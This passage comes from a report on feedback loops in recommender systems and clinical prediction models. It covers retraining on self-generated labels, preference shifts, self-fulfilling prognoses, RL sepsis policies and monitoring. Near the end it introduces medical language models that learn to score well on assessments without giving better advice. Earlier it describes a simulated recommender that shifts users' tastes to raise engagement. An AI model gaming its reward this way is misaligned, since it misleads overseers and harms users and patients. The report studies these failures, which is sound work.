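Over time, ranking also changes the chronological feed that researchers compare the ranked feed with. People tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and people who post may learn to write posts that the algorithm ranks highly. The difference between the two feeds could therefore stay constant while both move further from what users value. To detect this, researchers would have to measure both engagement and value repeatedly in the same people, and compare the results with those from people whose feeds the algorithm had not been ranking.

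## Evidence on whether recommender systems drift over time

The gap between engagement and what users value could widen in three ways. The platform may retrain its model on clicks that its own ranking produced, users' tastes may change in response to what they see, or creators may adapt their posts and videos to rank higher. All three can happen at once, but each needs separate evidence because, for example, users' tastes could keep changing even if the platform stopped retraining its model.

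Researchers have tested parts of each mechanism, but none of the studies in this section tracked what users value over time, so the evidence for a widening gap is indirect.

### When a loop runs away

A feedback loop doesn't have to run away. Let $g_t$ be how far a user's interests have moved from where they started after $t$ rounds of recommendations. Suppose a share $k$ of that distance carries over to the next round, and each round adds a push of size $b$:

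$$g_{t+1} = k\,g_t + b$$

If $k$ is below 1, the distance settles at $b/(1-k)$. If $k$ is 1 or more, it grows without limit, and theorists then call the loop degenerate. With a push of 1 per round:

| Rounds | Distance if $k = 0.8$ | Distance if $k = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 1,164 |

Boredom, friends and other sources of news lower $k$ by pulling people back towards their old interests. A recommender system raises $k$ if it responds to each change in taste with stronger material of the same kind. The equation is simplified, since real interests cover many topics and can't grow for ever, but it tells us to look in the evidence for whether a change lasts and whether it grows.

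### Retraining on the system's own clicks

The model ranks the available videos, and users click on some of those near the top. The platform logs the clicks and retrains the model on them. The new model therefore has the most training data on the videos that the old one ranked highly.

Suppose users would click on 12% of gardening videos and 10% of cooking videos. By bad luck, the first 20 gardening videos get only one click, so the model estimates their rate at 5% and shows only cooking videos from then on. Each retraining adds data about cooking and none about gardening, so the estimate for gardening is still 5% after a million more clicks.

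*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) makes a similar point with a toy film recommender. When the recommender is trained on ratings of its own recommendations, it wrongly predicts that two users have the same tastes and starts recommending the same films to both. A version that recommends films at random does not make this error.

The gardening error is permanent, but it doesn't grow. It is a data-quality failure, because showing some videos at random would correct it without changing the target. Retraining widens the gap between engagement and value only if it increases engagement by giving users less of what they value.

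The best evidence from a deployed system comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), which studies a campaign that went wrong. A Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users tried to get people to go to bed. For about a week from 29 April 2022, it promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers to get some sleep. The platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, and stopped for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the rest.

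About 18% of users in the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of other users. Late-night use in the campaign group was 14.75% higher that week, and total use was 2.18% higher. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six more weeks before the difference faded. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

The mix of videos changed too. Games rose from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%, and stayed there on average over the following eight weeks. Books lost about 2.4% of their share. The kinds of video that gained the most tended to be those that had appeared more often in the feeds of people who liked celebrity content before the campaign.

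Luo and colleagues infer that the platform had been showing some users too little of this content. The campaign showed them some, they watched it, and the recommender used those views in its later updates. Nobody outside the platform saw the updates, so the inference depends on the pattern of results. Users watched a larger share of what the feed offered in almost every category, whereas reminders that only advertised celebrities should have increased interest in celebrity-related videos in particular. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video ranking doesn't control, didn't change.

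This explanation is plausible but uncertain. The platform's scores depend partly on the time of day, so people who stayed up later may have received different videos even if the model had learned nothing. Luo and colleagues also report that the recommended share of celebrity videos rose most among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of them, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The effect is also surprisingly large. The campaign changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a day's feed, yet the estimates imply that late-night use rose by 93% among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign.

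The experiment is good evidence that a brief change in what a platform shows can alter use and recommendations for weeks, but weaker evidence that retraining was the cause. The effects on use shrank over time, as they would with $k$ below 1, so the experiment gives no sign of a runaway loop. It is also unclear whether the gap between engagement and value widened. The campaign failed at its stated purpose, but according to Luo the feed became better at finding videos people wanted to watch, and the study didn't measure whether users were better off.

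### Changes in users' tastes

A user who sees more of a topic may come to like it and click on it more, which leads the system to offer more of it. This loop can occur without retraining if the model takes the user's recent clicks as an input. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* analyses such a loop mathematically and warns that a user who starts out watching some objectionable videos might end up seeking them out.

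Training a recommender system to maximise engagement over a long period instead of the next click creates a further risk that it will shift users' tastes. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because people who hold them are more predictable. A sequence of recommendations that moves users towards those tastes will eventually produce more engagement, and the usual measures of engagement don't penalise changing the user, so training will favour it.

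In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences could point in any direction on a circle. Nearly all the users started close to the same point. In two other regions of the circle, users chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. Users also tended to adopt preferences they expected the recommender to satisfy.

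Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise long-term engagement. They scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. They also trained a third recommender over the long term, with a reward that weighted all three scores equally.

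| Value of chosen items, judged by | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term, all three measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead raised engagement by 31%, but its users came to choose things that were worthless by their original standards. Judged by engagement alone, it would have looked like the best of the three. Rewarding all three measures prevented most of the damage but reduced engagement by 30%.

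The simulation shows that this kind of drift is possible, but not that it is common. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which the recommender would benefit from shifting users' preferences, and noted that nobody had measured how much this happens in practice. Because a change of taste isn't always harmful, they compared the results with random recommendations as well as with users' original preferences.

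They also tested whether a platform could predict such shifts before releasing a new recommender. They trained a model on past recommendations and choices and used it to simulate users' responses. The model correctly ranked the recommenders trained for the long term, but it overestimated the one that maximised engagement alone, predicting a total of 8.91 across the three measures when the true figure was 6.33. A platform that relied on such a forecast might choose the right system but underestimate the harm from maximising engagement alone.

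Results like these depend on how readily the simulated users change. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, point out that some earlier models assume people click on everything, and that others let a recommendation influence people who ignore it. In their own model, a recommendation has a direct effect only on someone who clicks. Leaving out the influence of friends, let $x_0$ be a user's original opinion, $x_t$ her present one and $u$ the opinion expressed in the recommended item. After a click, her opinion becomes

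$$x_{t+1} = \alpha x_0 + \beta x_t + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,u$$

If she doesn't click, the last term disappears and the other two weights scale up to sum to 1. Suppose $\alpha = 0.4$, $\beta = 0.3$, the original opinion is 0 and the feed always recommends 1. If the user clicks every time, her opinion moves to 0.3, then 0.39, and levels off at about 0.43. The paper assumes that $\alpha$ is at least as large as $\beta$, so at most half of any displacement from the original opinion carries over to the next step. This assumption rules out runaway drift.

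Mollabagher and Naghizadeh then consider a user who notices the change and clicks less. Suppose she halves her chance of clicking whenever her opinion is 0.2 or more from where it began. Her first click moves her opinion to 0.3, so her chance of clicking next time falls to 50%. If she then skips an item, her opinion drops back to about 0.13. In the full model, if the recommendations and her friends' opinions stay far enough from her original view, her chance of clicking eventually falls to zero. The feed can still influence her through her friends. She also misses content she would have enjoyed, so clicking less suits only people who care enough about keeping their opinions.

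The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues shows that a real feed can change its users' political views. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who completed it had been using X's chronological feed, and the researchers switched some of them to the ranked feed. After seven weeks, those who were switched were 0.11 standard deviations more conservative in their policy priorities than those who stayed, and 0.12 standard deviations more favourable to the Kremlin in their views on the war in Ukraine. The switch had no significant effect on partisanship, affective polarisation or well-being.

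The switch also changed whom people followed, and therefore which posts were available to any later version of the feed. Of those on the ranked feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. As a result, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts.

Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on their attitudes or on whom they followed. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the algorithm's influence persists after people stop using the ranked feed, which would explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effects from switching that feed off. But the experiment switched the ranked feed on and off for different groups of people, who had been using different feeds from the start, often by choice.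 A firmer test would put the same people on the ranked feed and later take them off it.

A deployed recommender can change users' opinions and habits, though the effects on X were small. The experiment measured attitudes only once, at the end, so it can't show whether the change was still growing. A shift in users' politics also doesn't show that the feed serves them worse. The only evidence that training for long-term engagement steers people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy comes from simulation.

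### Testing for runaway on YouTube

A popular version of the drift argument is that YouTube leads viewers to increasingly extreme videos. This is hard to test by observing users, because someone who watches extreme videos may have gone looking for them.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts to separate the recommender's effect from users' own choices. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of whom watched a lot of far-right content. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed only recommendations, with one choosing the top sidebar video, one a random sidebar video, and one a random homepage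 video.

On average, the bots that followed the algorithm ended up with less partisan videos than the real person watched, the opposite of what should happen if the algorithm pushed people towards extremes. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content, and it showed no significant trend over the 60 videos. Another test with viewers of far-left content gave similar results.

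Another experiment measured how quickly recommendations adjust when a person's interests change. Bots watched the videos in a far-right viewer's history, then switched to those in a moderate viewer's history. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 moderate videos. A few remained on the homepage after 90, and the homepage adjusted more slowly for bots with a longer far-right history. In terms of the loop equation, the sidebar carried over little of the earlier viewing history, and the homepage carried over somewhat more.

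This is strong evidence against the claim that following YouTube's recommendations leads steadily to extreme content, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also cite studies that followed real users for many months and found no average increase in how much radical content they consumed.

The study is weaker evidence against drift in general. Bots have no opinions to change, so the study can't show whether a recommender alters people's tastes. The bots also watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, which left little time for YouTube to retrain its models or for video makers to respond. The real viewers had chosen their videos on a site full of recommendations, so earlier recommendations may have shaped some of what the study counts as their own preferences. The study also measured partisanship, which is different from value to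 the viewer. Whether recommenders push people towards extremes remains disputed, though the better evidence from YouTube suggests they don't.

### Producers who adapt to the metric

The third mechanism works through the supply of content. When a platform gives more weight to a particular reaction, posts that provoke it reach more people, and publishers notice and make more of them. The feed then changes even if the ranking formula stays the same.

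Suppose a feed is twice as likely to show a provocative post as any other. If provocative posts make up 20% of what people publish, they make up 33% of the feed. If publishers respond by posting more of them, until they make up 40% of posts, their share of the feed rises to 57%. An auditor who compared the ranked feed with an unranked one would find a difference of 13 percentage points before the change and 17 after it, so the comparison would miss most of the 24-point rise in the feed's share.

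The best-known case is Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" update of early 2018, which gave shares and reactions much more weight in ranking posts. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from leaked documents, that Facebook researchers had found publishers and political parties turning to outrage and sensationalism because such posts did well under the new ranking. This is direct evidence that producers adapted, but it doesn't establish how much difference their adaptation made, because the update applied to the whole platform at once and left no comparison group of publishers.

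In *Ranking for Engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) used surveys from Italy and the United States to study the update's effect on the public. They compared people who relied on the internet, and Facebook in particular, for political information with people who didn't. After the update, the first group became more likely to report extreme political positions and showed more affective polarisation, relative to the second. The increase in extreme positions may have taken time to appear.

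This comparison is informative only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is hard to be sure of because much else was happening in politics at the time. The result is also in some tension with randomised experiments on Facebook in 2020, which changed the feed and found no significant effect on political attitudes. Germano and colleagues suggest that those experiments were too short, and that changing the feed for a few people can't reproduce the effects of changing it for everyone. One effect the experiments would miss is any response by publishers, who have no reason to adapt to a small experiment.

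Even if the survey result is right, publishers needn't be the cause. Germano and colleagues explain it with a model in which the stock of news items never changes. An item's popularity is its number of clicks plus $\eta$ times its number of likes and shares. People tend to click on items that rank highly and that agree with them, and people with extreme views are more likely to share. Raising $\eta$ therefore moves extreme items up the ranking, where they get more clicks, which keeps them there. Engagement and polarisation both rise as a result.

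Producer adaptation has been reported in deployed systems but not isolated from the other mechanisms. Ordinary users may adapt too. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev's team hid toxic posts from people, those people's own posts became less toxic. But they were responding to what they saw, unlike publishers who study the ranking and respond to its metric.

### Conditions for drift

These mechanisms depend on features of the system and its surroundings that an auditor can check for in a hospital.

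| Condition | How it arises in a recommender | Question for a clinical system |
|---|---|---|
| The system influences its own labels | People can click only on what the feed offers | Does the score affect who gets a test, diagnosis or treatment that later counts as the outcome? |
| Developers retrain on those labels | The platform updates its models with recent views | How often do developers refit the model, and do they use patients it has already scored? |
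| Feedback is fast | A user watches or skips a video within seconds | How long does it take for the outcome to reach the records? |
| Few labels come from outside the loop | Videos with low scores get few views | Does anyone record outcomes for a sample of patients chosen without regard to the score? |
| People respond to the system | Users change their tastes, and publishers change their posts | Do staff, patients or managers behave differently because of the score, or gain by changing it? |
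| Little pulls the system back | Stronger material follows each change in taste | Does anyone regularly compare the target with the clinical goal and correct the model? |

Retraining can create a loop only if the first two conditions both hold. A hospital that never retrains its model avoids that loop, but its staff may still change what they record or whom they test.

The speed of feedback affects how soon drift appears. A video platform gets hundreds of responses a day from each user, while each new set of labels for a model that predicts next year's costs takes a year to arrive. For such a model, the ten rounds at $k = 1.1$ in the table of distances above would take ten years. A model that predicts events a few hours ahead could go through ten rounds in ten months if the hospital refits it every month.

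## Checking whether a clinical model changes the data it is judged on

A clinical model can be in a feedback loop even if nobody retrains it. Suppose a model predicts that a patient's kidneys will fail, and her doctor changes her treatment in response. The new treatment changes her chance of kidney failure, and the record shows only what happened after it. The hospital judges the prediction by that outcome, and may later use it as a label when refitting the model. So any model whose predictions change patients' outcomes meets the most basic condition for drift, which is that a system influences its own labels.

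Depending on what doctors do with the predictions, this loop can make a helpful model look bad or a harmful one look good.

### A warning that works and a prophecy that comes true

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a 40% risk of acute kidney injury and 900 have a 5% risk. A model predicts both risks exactly. Doctors receive a warning about each of the 100 high-risk patients, stop the drugs that strain their kidneys, and bring their risk down to 10%.

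*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite case. A medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it decides to reserve the therapy for patients with the best chance of surviving six months. A model predicts that chance from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the therapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients the therapy was helping.

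Suppose that, of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 would survive six months whether or not they received radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 30 would survive six months with radiotherapy and 15 without it.

| | Kidney warnings | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the patients whose care changes | 40% injured | 30% survive |
| What happened to such patients before | 40% injured | 30% survived |
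| What happens once doctors use the model | 10% injured | 15% survive |
| Effect on patients | 30 fewer injuries | 15 more deaths |
| AUROC before | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| AUROC once doctors use the model | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The kidney model's warnings nearly erased the difference between high-risk and low-risk patients, so the model now seems barely better than chance. The radiotherapy model widened the difference between its two groups, so it seems to have improved.

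Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model like the kidney one as a victim of its own success, and point out that the models paired with the most successful treatments may have the lowest measured accuracy. Their example of a self-fulfilling prophecy is a hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. A model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Without ECMO they die, and when the hospital refits the model on their records, the prediction falls to 0%. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital won't find out that it could now save these patients.

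A prophecy can also do damage without changing the outcome, and *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls such cases "operative". If doctors act on a prediction of death by withdrawing treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the death seems to confirm the prediction, but a death after withdrawal would have seemed to confirm a wrong prediction too.

The radiotherapy model has a misspecified objective because it predicted who would survive, when the centre needed to know who would benefit from radiotherapy. The harm would remain even if its survival records were perfect. This is Tal's point about outcomes that treatment has already changed. The kidney model isn't harming anyone yet, but patients could be harmed if the hospital reacts to the lower AUROC by switching the model off or refitting it.

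### When a rise in accuracy means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a model will be both harmful and self-fulfilling, which they define as having an AUROC that stays the same or rises once doctors use it. They considered a simple setting in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature $x$, doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, and they now treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. Let $Y_1$ be a patient's outcome with treatment and $Y_0$ the outcome without it, where 1 means that the predicted event happens. The model is certain to be self-fulfilling if, for every $x$,

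$$P(Y_1 = 1 \mid x) \ge P(Y_0 = 1 \mid x)$$

If the event is survival, this means treatment never lowers anyone's chance of surviving. The model is harmful if it takes treatment away from a group that treatment helps, or gives treatment to a group that it hurts. An ordinary policy can meet these conditions. If a treatment helps everyone, everyone used to get it, and a hospital now reserves it for the patients with the best predicted survival, the model will do harm and its AUROC won't fall. Something close to this already happens in small cell lung cancer, where prognostic scores are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment.

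The change in AUROC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on who got treatment before:

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients expected to do well | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients expected to do well | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients expected to do badly | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
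| Patients expected to do badly | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the top row and the kidney model in the bottom one. The table works because only one group's treatment changes. When AUROC rises, the two groups' outcomes have moved apart, so if we know which group's care changed, we can tell whether the change helped or harmed that group.

In numerical experiments that didn't assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1. They also showed that a model's accuracy on historical data, including data from other hospitals, doesn't determine whether using the model will help.

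Calibration, by contrast, went from perfect to bad in both invented models, because treatment changed the outcomes they were predicting. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can stay calibrated after doctors start using it only if, for each group, treatment stayed the same or made no difference to the outcome. A hospital that sees unchanged calibration therefore has reason to suspect that the model isn't helping anyone.

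Poor calibration isn't proof of a benefit, though, as the radiotherapy model shows. Refitting that model on the centre's new records would also hide the evidence, because the model would then predict 15% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, 15% of them would survive, and the model would look perfectly calibrated even though the policy is harmful.

The proofs assume that the mix of patients stays the same and that the old policy was to treat all or none. With more features, a model could help some patients and hurt others who have the same score, leaving overall calibration unchanged. But the simple setting shows that monitoring accuracy alone can't protect patients. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the monitoring that US and European drug regulators had proposed still focused mainly on predictive performance.

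### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

If the hospital refits the kidney model on a year of records from after the warnings began, the model will predict a 10% risk for patients whose untreated risk is 40%. If the warning threshold is 20%, these patients will no longer trigger warnings or get the treatment that had kept their risk low. Including records from before the warnings only delays this. With one year of those records and three years of later ones, the predicted risk is 17.5%, already below the threshold.

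Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this process with records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They divided the Boston records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death in one period and assumed doctors used it in the next. When the model correctly predicted a death, the simulated doctors sometimes prevented it, and the record changed from "died" to "survived". The team then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated these steps. Their 2022 preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, describes the simulations in more detail.

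They set each model's threshold to catch 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it did not flag. Even when doctors prevented only one in twenty of the correctly predicted deaths, a single retraining lowered AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, which would raise false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. Most of the damage came in the first one or two rounds of retraining, after which performance roughly levelled off.

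The drop is surprisingly large for so few altered records, and successful treatment may not explain all of it. In these runs, Vaid and colleagues also relabeled 1% of the correctly predicted survivors as deaths, to represent patients whom doctors neglected because the model had predicted they would survive. These deaths are hard to predict, and a model that must still catch 90% of all deaths needs a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms. However, Vaid and colleagues report that retraining impairs a model even when there is little or no neglect.

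A model can also damage the data used to train another model. In a second simulation, doctors used a model that predicted kidney injury, and the team then built a new model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When using the kidney model prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths were no longer in the records. This lowered the new model's specificity from 0.63 to 0.54, but its AUROC only from 0.86 to 0.83.

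Vaid and colleagues also simulated using both models at once. They assumed that acting on one model's prediction changes the patient enough to make the other's prediction invalid. Each model made 23,053 predictions. When doctors acted on 10% of correct warnings, 259 predictions across the two models became invalid. At 75%, 12,803 did. The share of predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death. These figures depend heavily on the assumption, since many treatments would leave the other prediction roughly right. A hospital can avoid the problem by recalculating every score after a change in treatment.

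*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers the reverse case, in which a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, a doctor therefore gives palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies as a result. The recorded death makes the mistaken prediction look correct, and the next version of the model learns from that record.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients would survive if treated, and the hospital sets the threshold so that the model flags 20% of survivors. The model flags 180 of these patients, doctors withhold treatment from everyone flagged, and all 180 die. The records now contain only 720 survivors. If the hospital resets the threshold to flag 20% of those, the next version will flag 324 of every 900 patients who could have survived, or 36%. After one more update, the model will flag 49%. The hospital can't detect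 this change from its records, because each version flags 20% of the recorded survivors. If the model still ranks patients in the same order, its AUROC on clean data won't change either.

Adam and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated the loop on 31,269 intensive care stays. The share of survivors wrongly flagged kept growing while AUROC stayed stable for a simple model. Updating only on recent records made the problem worse, although it is sensible when a hospital's practice has shifted and there is no loop. A more flexible model's AUROC did fall, and that model did better when trained once on the earliest records than when refitted every year within the loop.

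They call this a worst-case analysis because it assumes that every wrongly flagged patient dies if the doctor follows the model. The damage grew more slowly when the simulated doctors sometimes overruled the model.

Both teams altered historical records according to assumed rules, so their results don't show how often such loops occur in working hospitals. In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* noted that feedback loops had appeared in predictive policing but not yet in healthcare. Loops in healthcare would be hard to spot, because the records would look as though the model were right or had stopped working.

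### Policies that maximise a reward

Some systems recommend treatments instead of predicting outcomes. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program looks for the policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) that brings the most reward.

The best-known clinical example is the AI Clinician, described by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. The program used past intensive care records to calculate the average return of each treatment option on a scale from −100 to 100, based on whether patients were alive after 90 days. If survival counts as 100 and death as −100, a treatment after which 80% of patients survive has an average return of 60. Policy iteration then repeatedly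 replaced each choice with one that had a higher expected return until no further improvement was found. According to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, the resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given.

Komorowski and colleagues reported that the policy's estimated value was reliably higher than that of the doctors' treatment. In a separate set of patients, mortality was lowest among those whose doctors gave the doses the policy recommended.

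Both results come from records of patients whom doctors treated without the policy, and most of the criticism concerns whether these records can show how well the policy would work. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter (2019) challenged the work directly and complained that such research gets too little oversight. Komorowski's team published further details of its method the same year.

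Estimating a new policy's value from old records is called off-policy evaluation. A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled what the policy would have chosen. For a patient in condition $s_t$ who received treatment $a_t$ at each step $t$, the weight is

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_e$ is the new policy's probability of choosing that treatment and $\pi_b$ is the doctors'. Suppose the new policy always recommends one dose, and doctors chose that dose half the time. After five decisions, only one patient in 32 has had the recommended treatment throughout, and that patient counts 32 times. After ten decisions, about one patient in 1,000 remains, so the estimate may depend on whether a single person lived. For reasons like this, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational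 Health Settings* (2018) considers all the estimators it examined unreliable for sepsis treatment. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a 2019 survey, adds that nobody knows the doctors' probabilities, so researchers have to estimate these from the records too.

A dangerous policy can get an excellent score. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the example of a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Suppose 60 of 100 critical patients and 45 of 900 others died, so overall survival was 89.5%. Doctors treated all the critical patients, so those cases don't match the policy and get a weight of zero. If the policy matches the doctors' decisions for everyone else, its estimated survival is 95%.

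Real training has produced a less extreme version of this mistake. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a learned policy that recommended less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis. One likely reason is that doctors give the most treatment to the patients who are most likely to die, so heavy treatment is associated with death in the records. The same problem could explain why mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations. Patients who needed unusual doses may have been sicker in ways the records didn't capture.

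The separating question sorts these criticisms as follows:

| Criticism | Kind of problem | What would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors chose doses for reasons missing from the records | Data | Recording those reasons, or assigning treatment at random |
| Few or no patients received what the policy recommends | Data | Trying the policy under supervision, since more records of the same practice may not help |
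| Researchers must guess how likely doctors were to choose each dose | Data | Random assignment with known probabilities |
| Survival at 90 days leaves out disability, suffering and later death | Objective | A different reward |

The main criticisms are about data. Survival matches what sepsis doctors want much more closely than cost matches medical need. With perfect evidence about what each dose does, a policy that maximised survival would probably be a good one.

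A late reward is also easy to mistake for a wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a similar sepsis model with 25 dose combinations and a reward only at the end of the patient's stay. Such sparse feedback makes it hard to learn which dose helped, but unlimited data would solve that without a new reward. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, instead built a reward from factors that contribute to death and indicators in treatment guidelines. This provides more feedback at each step, but it also adds proxies, so a policy could earn reward by improving the indicators without saving more patients.

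If doctors did adopt such a policy, it would soon become harder to evaluate. Once everyone follows its recommendations, the records no longer contain patients in the same condition who received other doses, so nobody can tell whether those doses would have worked better.

### Designing the monitoring

A hospital can detect these loops if it plans for them before switching the model on. It needs to keep four kinds of evidence.

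The hospital should keep a log of each patient's score, when a doctor saw it, and what treatment followed. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid has urged health systems to track the people affected by predictions. Balcarcel and colleagues explain how such a log helps interpret a fall in accuracy. If accuracy falls where doctors follow the model's recommendations closely, the model may be succeeding, but a fall where doctors ignore them needs another explanation.

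The log should include the dose the doctor chose as well as whether the doctor accepted the advice, because a doctor who rejects the suggested dose but picks one close to it may still have been influenced. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment with critical care physicians, sorts their choices into treatment plans that were mentioned, plans adjacent to those, and others.

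Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigns groups of caregivers to work with or without access to the model. Randomising whole wards is better than randomising patients, because a doctor who sees a warning about one patient may treat the next one differently. Balcarcel and colleagues also favour such trials but warn that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

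A staggered rollout is often easier to arrange. The hospital introduces the model one ward at a time, in random order, and compares each ward with those still waiting. Suppose kidney injuries fall from 8.5% to 5.5% in wards with the model, and from 8.5% to 7.5% in the waiting wards, perhaps because the hospital switched to a safer contrast dye. The model then accounts for only two of the three percentage points. If the hospital had only compared rates before and after the model was introduced, it would have attributed all three to the model.

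The comparison should cover deaths, injuries and treatments as well as accuracy, broken down by predicted risk, since a benefit to one group can hide harm to another. Wards still waiting for the model can also calculate scores without showing them to anyone. In the kidney example, 40% of the high-risk patients in those wards would still be injured, which would show that the model had not become less accurate and that treatment had lowered the injury rate to 10% in the other wards.

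Developers who have records of each treatment and the reasons for it can refit the model using prediction under intervention, the method suggested for the pneumonia model. Simpler fixes have mixed results. In Vaid's simulations, removing patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction did not fully restore performance. Neither did adding a marker for those patients, partly because models relied too heavily on it. In Adam's simulation, by contrast, dropping every new patient whom the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing only the false labels. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, but acknowledges that this leaves the model less to learn from.

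Much of this evidence disappears if every patient is exposed to the model:

| Check | If every patient is exposed |
|---|---|
| Log of predictions and actions | Still shows what doctors did, but not what would have happened otherwise |
| Outcomes compared with wards lacking the model | Fails, leaving only a before-and-after comparison |
| Accuracy of hidden scores | Fails, because no scores are hidden |
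| Refitting with treatment recorded | Fails for high-risk patients if all of them get the same treatment |

Adam and colleagues propose a test that needs no comparison group. It checks whether the share of recorded positive cases that the model had flagged rises significantly after the model is introduced. This could catch a self-fulfilling prophecy, but a distribution shift could produce the same rise. Successful warnings lower the share, from 47% to 18% in the kidney example.

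A hospital that already uses a model everywhere could hide the scores in a few randomly chosen wards for several months. Staff may object if they believe the model's warnings save lives, though they can't be sure without a comparison. If the hospital decides not to hide the scores, it can use van Amsterdam's table of AUROC changes to judge roughly whether the model has done harm, provided that doctors previously treated everyone or no one and that the mix of patients hasn't changed.

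## Checking whether a medical language model is exploiting its reward

The AI Clinician's reward depended on whether patients were alive after 90 days. A language model that answers patients' questions can rarely learn from such an outcome, because nobody records what happened to the person who asked. Developers instead train it to score well on an assessment of its answers, and it can learn to do so without giving better advice.

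### How a model learns from marks

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives it most of its medical knowledge. Developers then usually train it to imitate examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, each answer gets a score, and a program adjusts the model to make answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely.

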